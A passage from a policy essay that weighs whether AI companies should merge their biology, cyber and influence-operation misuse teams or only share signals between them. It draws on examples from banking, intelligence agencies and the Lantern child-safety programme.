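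The reported reasons for merging physical and computer security, or not, are more informative than the praise for merging. According to New Zealand Security's *The State of Security Convergence* (2019), the main motive was to align security with the company's wider goals. A company can do that without becoming any harder to attack. The main barrier was the difference in culture and skills between the two kinds of staff. The merged weapons office faced the same barrier, although physical and computer security have more in common than virology and propaganda do.

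Banks face a choice that is closer to AI misuse, because a criminal who breaks into a customer's account usually does so to steal money. In 2016 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit encouraged banks to have their cybersecurity, fraud and anti-money-laundering staff share information. The consultancy McKinsey later described a range of arrangements, from closer cooperation between separate units to a single combined unit. These are recommendations, and testing them would mean comparing losses at similar banks that made different choices. This would still be easier than testing AI safeguards, because banks know fairly accurately how much they lose to fraud.

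### How AI organisations divide the work

AI developers already use both joint and separate teams. Anthropic builds its biology and cyber classifiers separately and vets customers by field, but one group of investigators covers all seven of its harm areas. The UK's AI Security Institute has specialists in chemical and biological misuse and in cyber misuse, as well as a red team that tests safeguards of every kind.

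The red team's work shows what a shared function can add. Testers who worked only on biology would have had no reason to discover that one model's safeguards against other harms were much weaker than its biological ones. A team with a broad remit can therefore find a gap in strength even if the specialists stay in separate teams. It may still miss a customer whose misuse spans several areas, because finding one is a different task.

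Companies also need ways to share information with one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and capabilities of concern. The agreement concentrates on advanced cyber threats and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It therefore covers biology and cyber misuse together, which most government bodies cannot do, but influence operations are outside its main focus. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security with critical infrastructure operators.

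To judge whether an agreement to share warnings works, outsiders would need to know how many warnings companies sent, how quickly the recipients acted, and how many of the accounts they closed belonged to innocent people. Lantern, a programme in another field, has published a figure of this kind. The Tech Coalition runs it so that technology companies can share signs of child sexual exploitation. During its pilot, the file-storage company Mega passed on web addresses it had removed, and Meta used them to take action against more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages.

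This shows that companies can act on one another's signals without sharing a team, but not how many of the accounts Meta would have found anyway. Lantern also deals with only one kind of harm, on which companies and the law agree unusually well. Companies might find it much harder to agree on what counts as an influence operation.

### Whether to merge teams or only share signals

Critics fear that mergers dilute expertise. The merged weapons office provides some evidence for this, because its nuclear analysts' gap assessment disappeared even though other agencies depended on it. At an AI company, a manager responsible for every kind of misuse might move staff to whichever threat was in the news, and a reviewer expected to judge everything might judge virology badly. But a specialist team can also lose people or funding, and a broader team may be better able to cover for someone who leaves.

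Sharing sensitive knowledge is a more serious concern, particularly in biology. After the 2001 attacks, the US State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a network that large numbers of military staff could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, leaked about 250,000 of them. Sharing the cables too widely thus led the State Department to cut off access to its database. A company that let every investigator read its most dangerous biology files would run the same risk, and after a leak it could not make the information secret again.

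A merged team can also become a single point of failure. When the weapons office risked losing its legal authority, the uncertainty affected its nuclear, chemical and biological work all at once. In an AI company, one bad manager, budget cut or faulty database could weaken every safeguard that depended on the joint team, and so cancel part of what the company gained by merging its defences.

The usual reply is that teams can share signals and agree on hand-offs without merging. A biology investigator could tell a colleague on the cyber team that an account has been moderately worrying since March, without explaining what the user asked about. The colleague would then know to look more closely at the same customer's cyber activity. This would provide much of the benefit of pooling evidence while keeping the dangerous details within the biology team and leaving the specialists in their own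 teams.

This reply is convincing but incomplete, because the biosurveillance centre shows how such arrangements can fail. Its partners stayed separate and were supposed to send it information, but most didn't. A single AI company has an advantage, because its head can order teams to share information, whereas the centre had little power over other government departments. Competing companies are in a position much more like the centre's. For them, direct contact between specialists may work better than a new central body, just as federal health agencies got information faster from one another than from the centre.

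Sharing information also fails if nobody has to act on it, as happened with the FBI's 2015 warning to the Democratic National Committee. Each hand-off therefore needs a named recipient who either accepts the case or returns it, and the first team should remain responsible until the recipient accepts it. A company could require this without moving employees between teams.

A few cases will need more than a signal. If two teams each have a weak suspicion about the same account, it may take someone who can question both teams to find out whether one innocent explanation accounts for everything. A company could appoint one investigator for such cases, with the authority to call on any specialist and see whatever files the case requires. The 9/11 Commission found a similar role missing, and filling it depends more on giving one person authority over a case than on merging departments.
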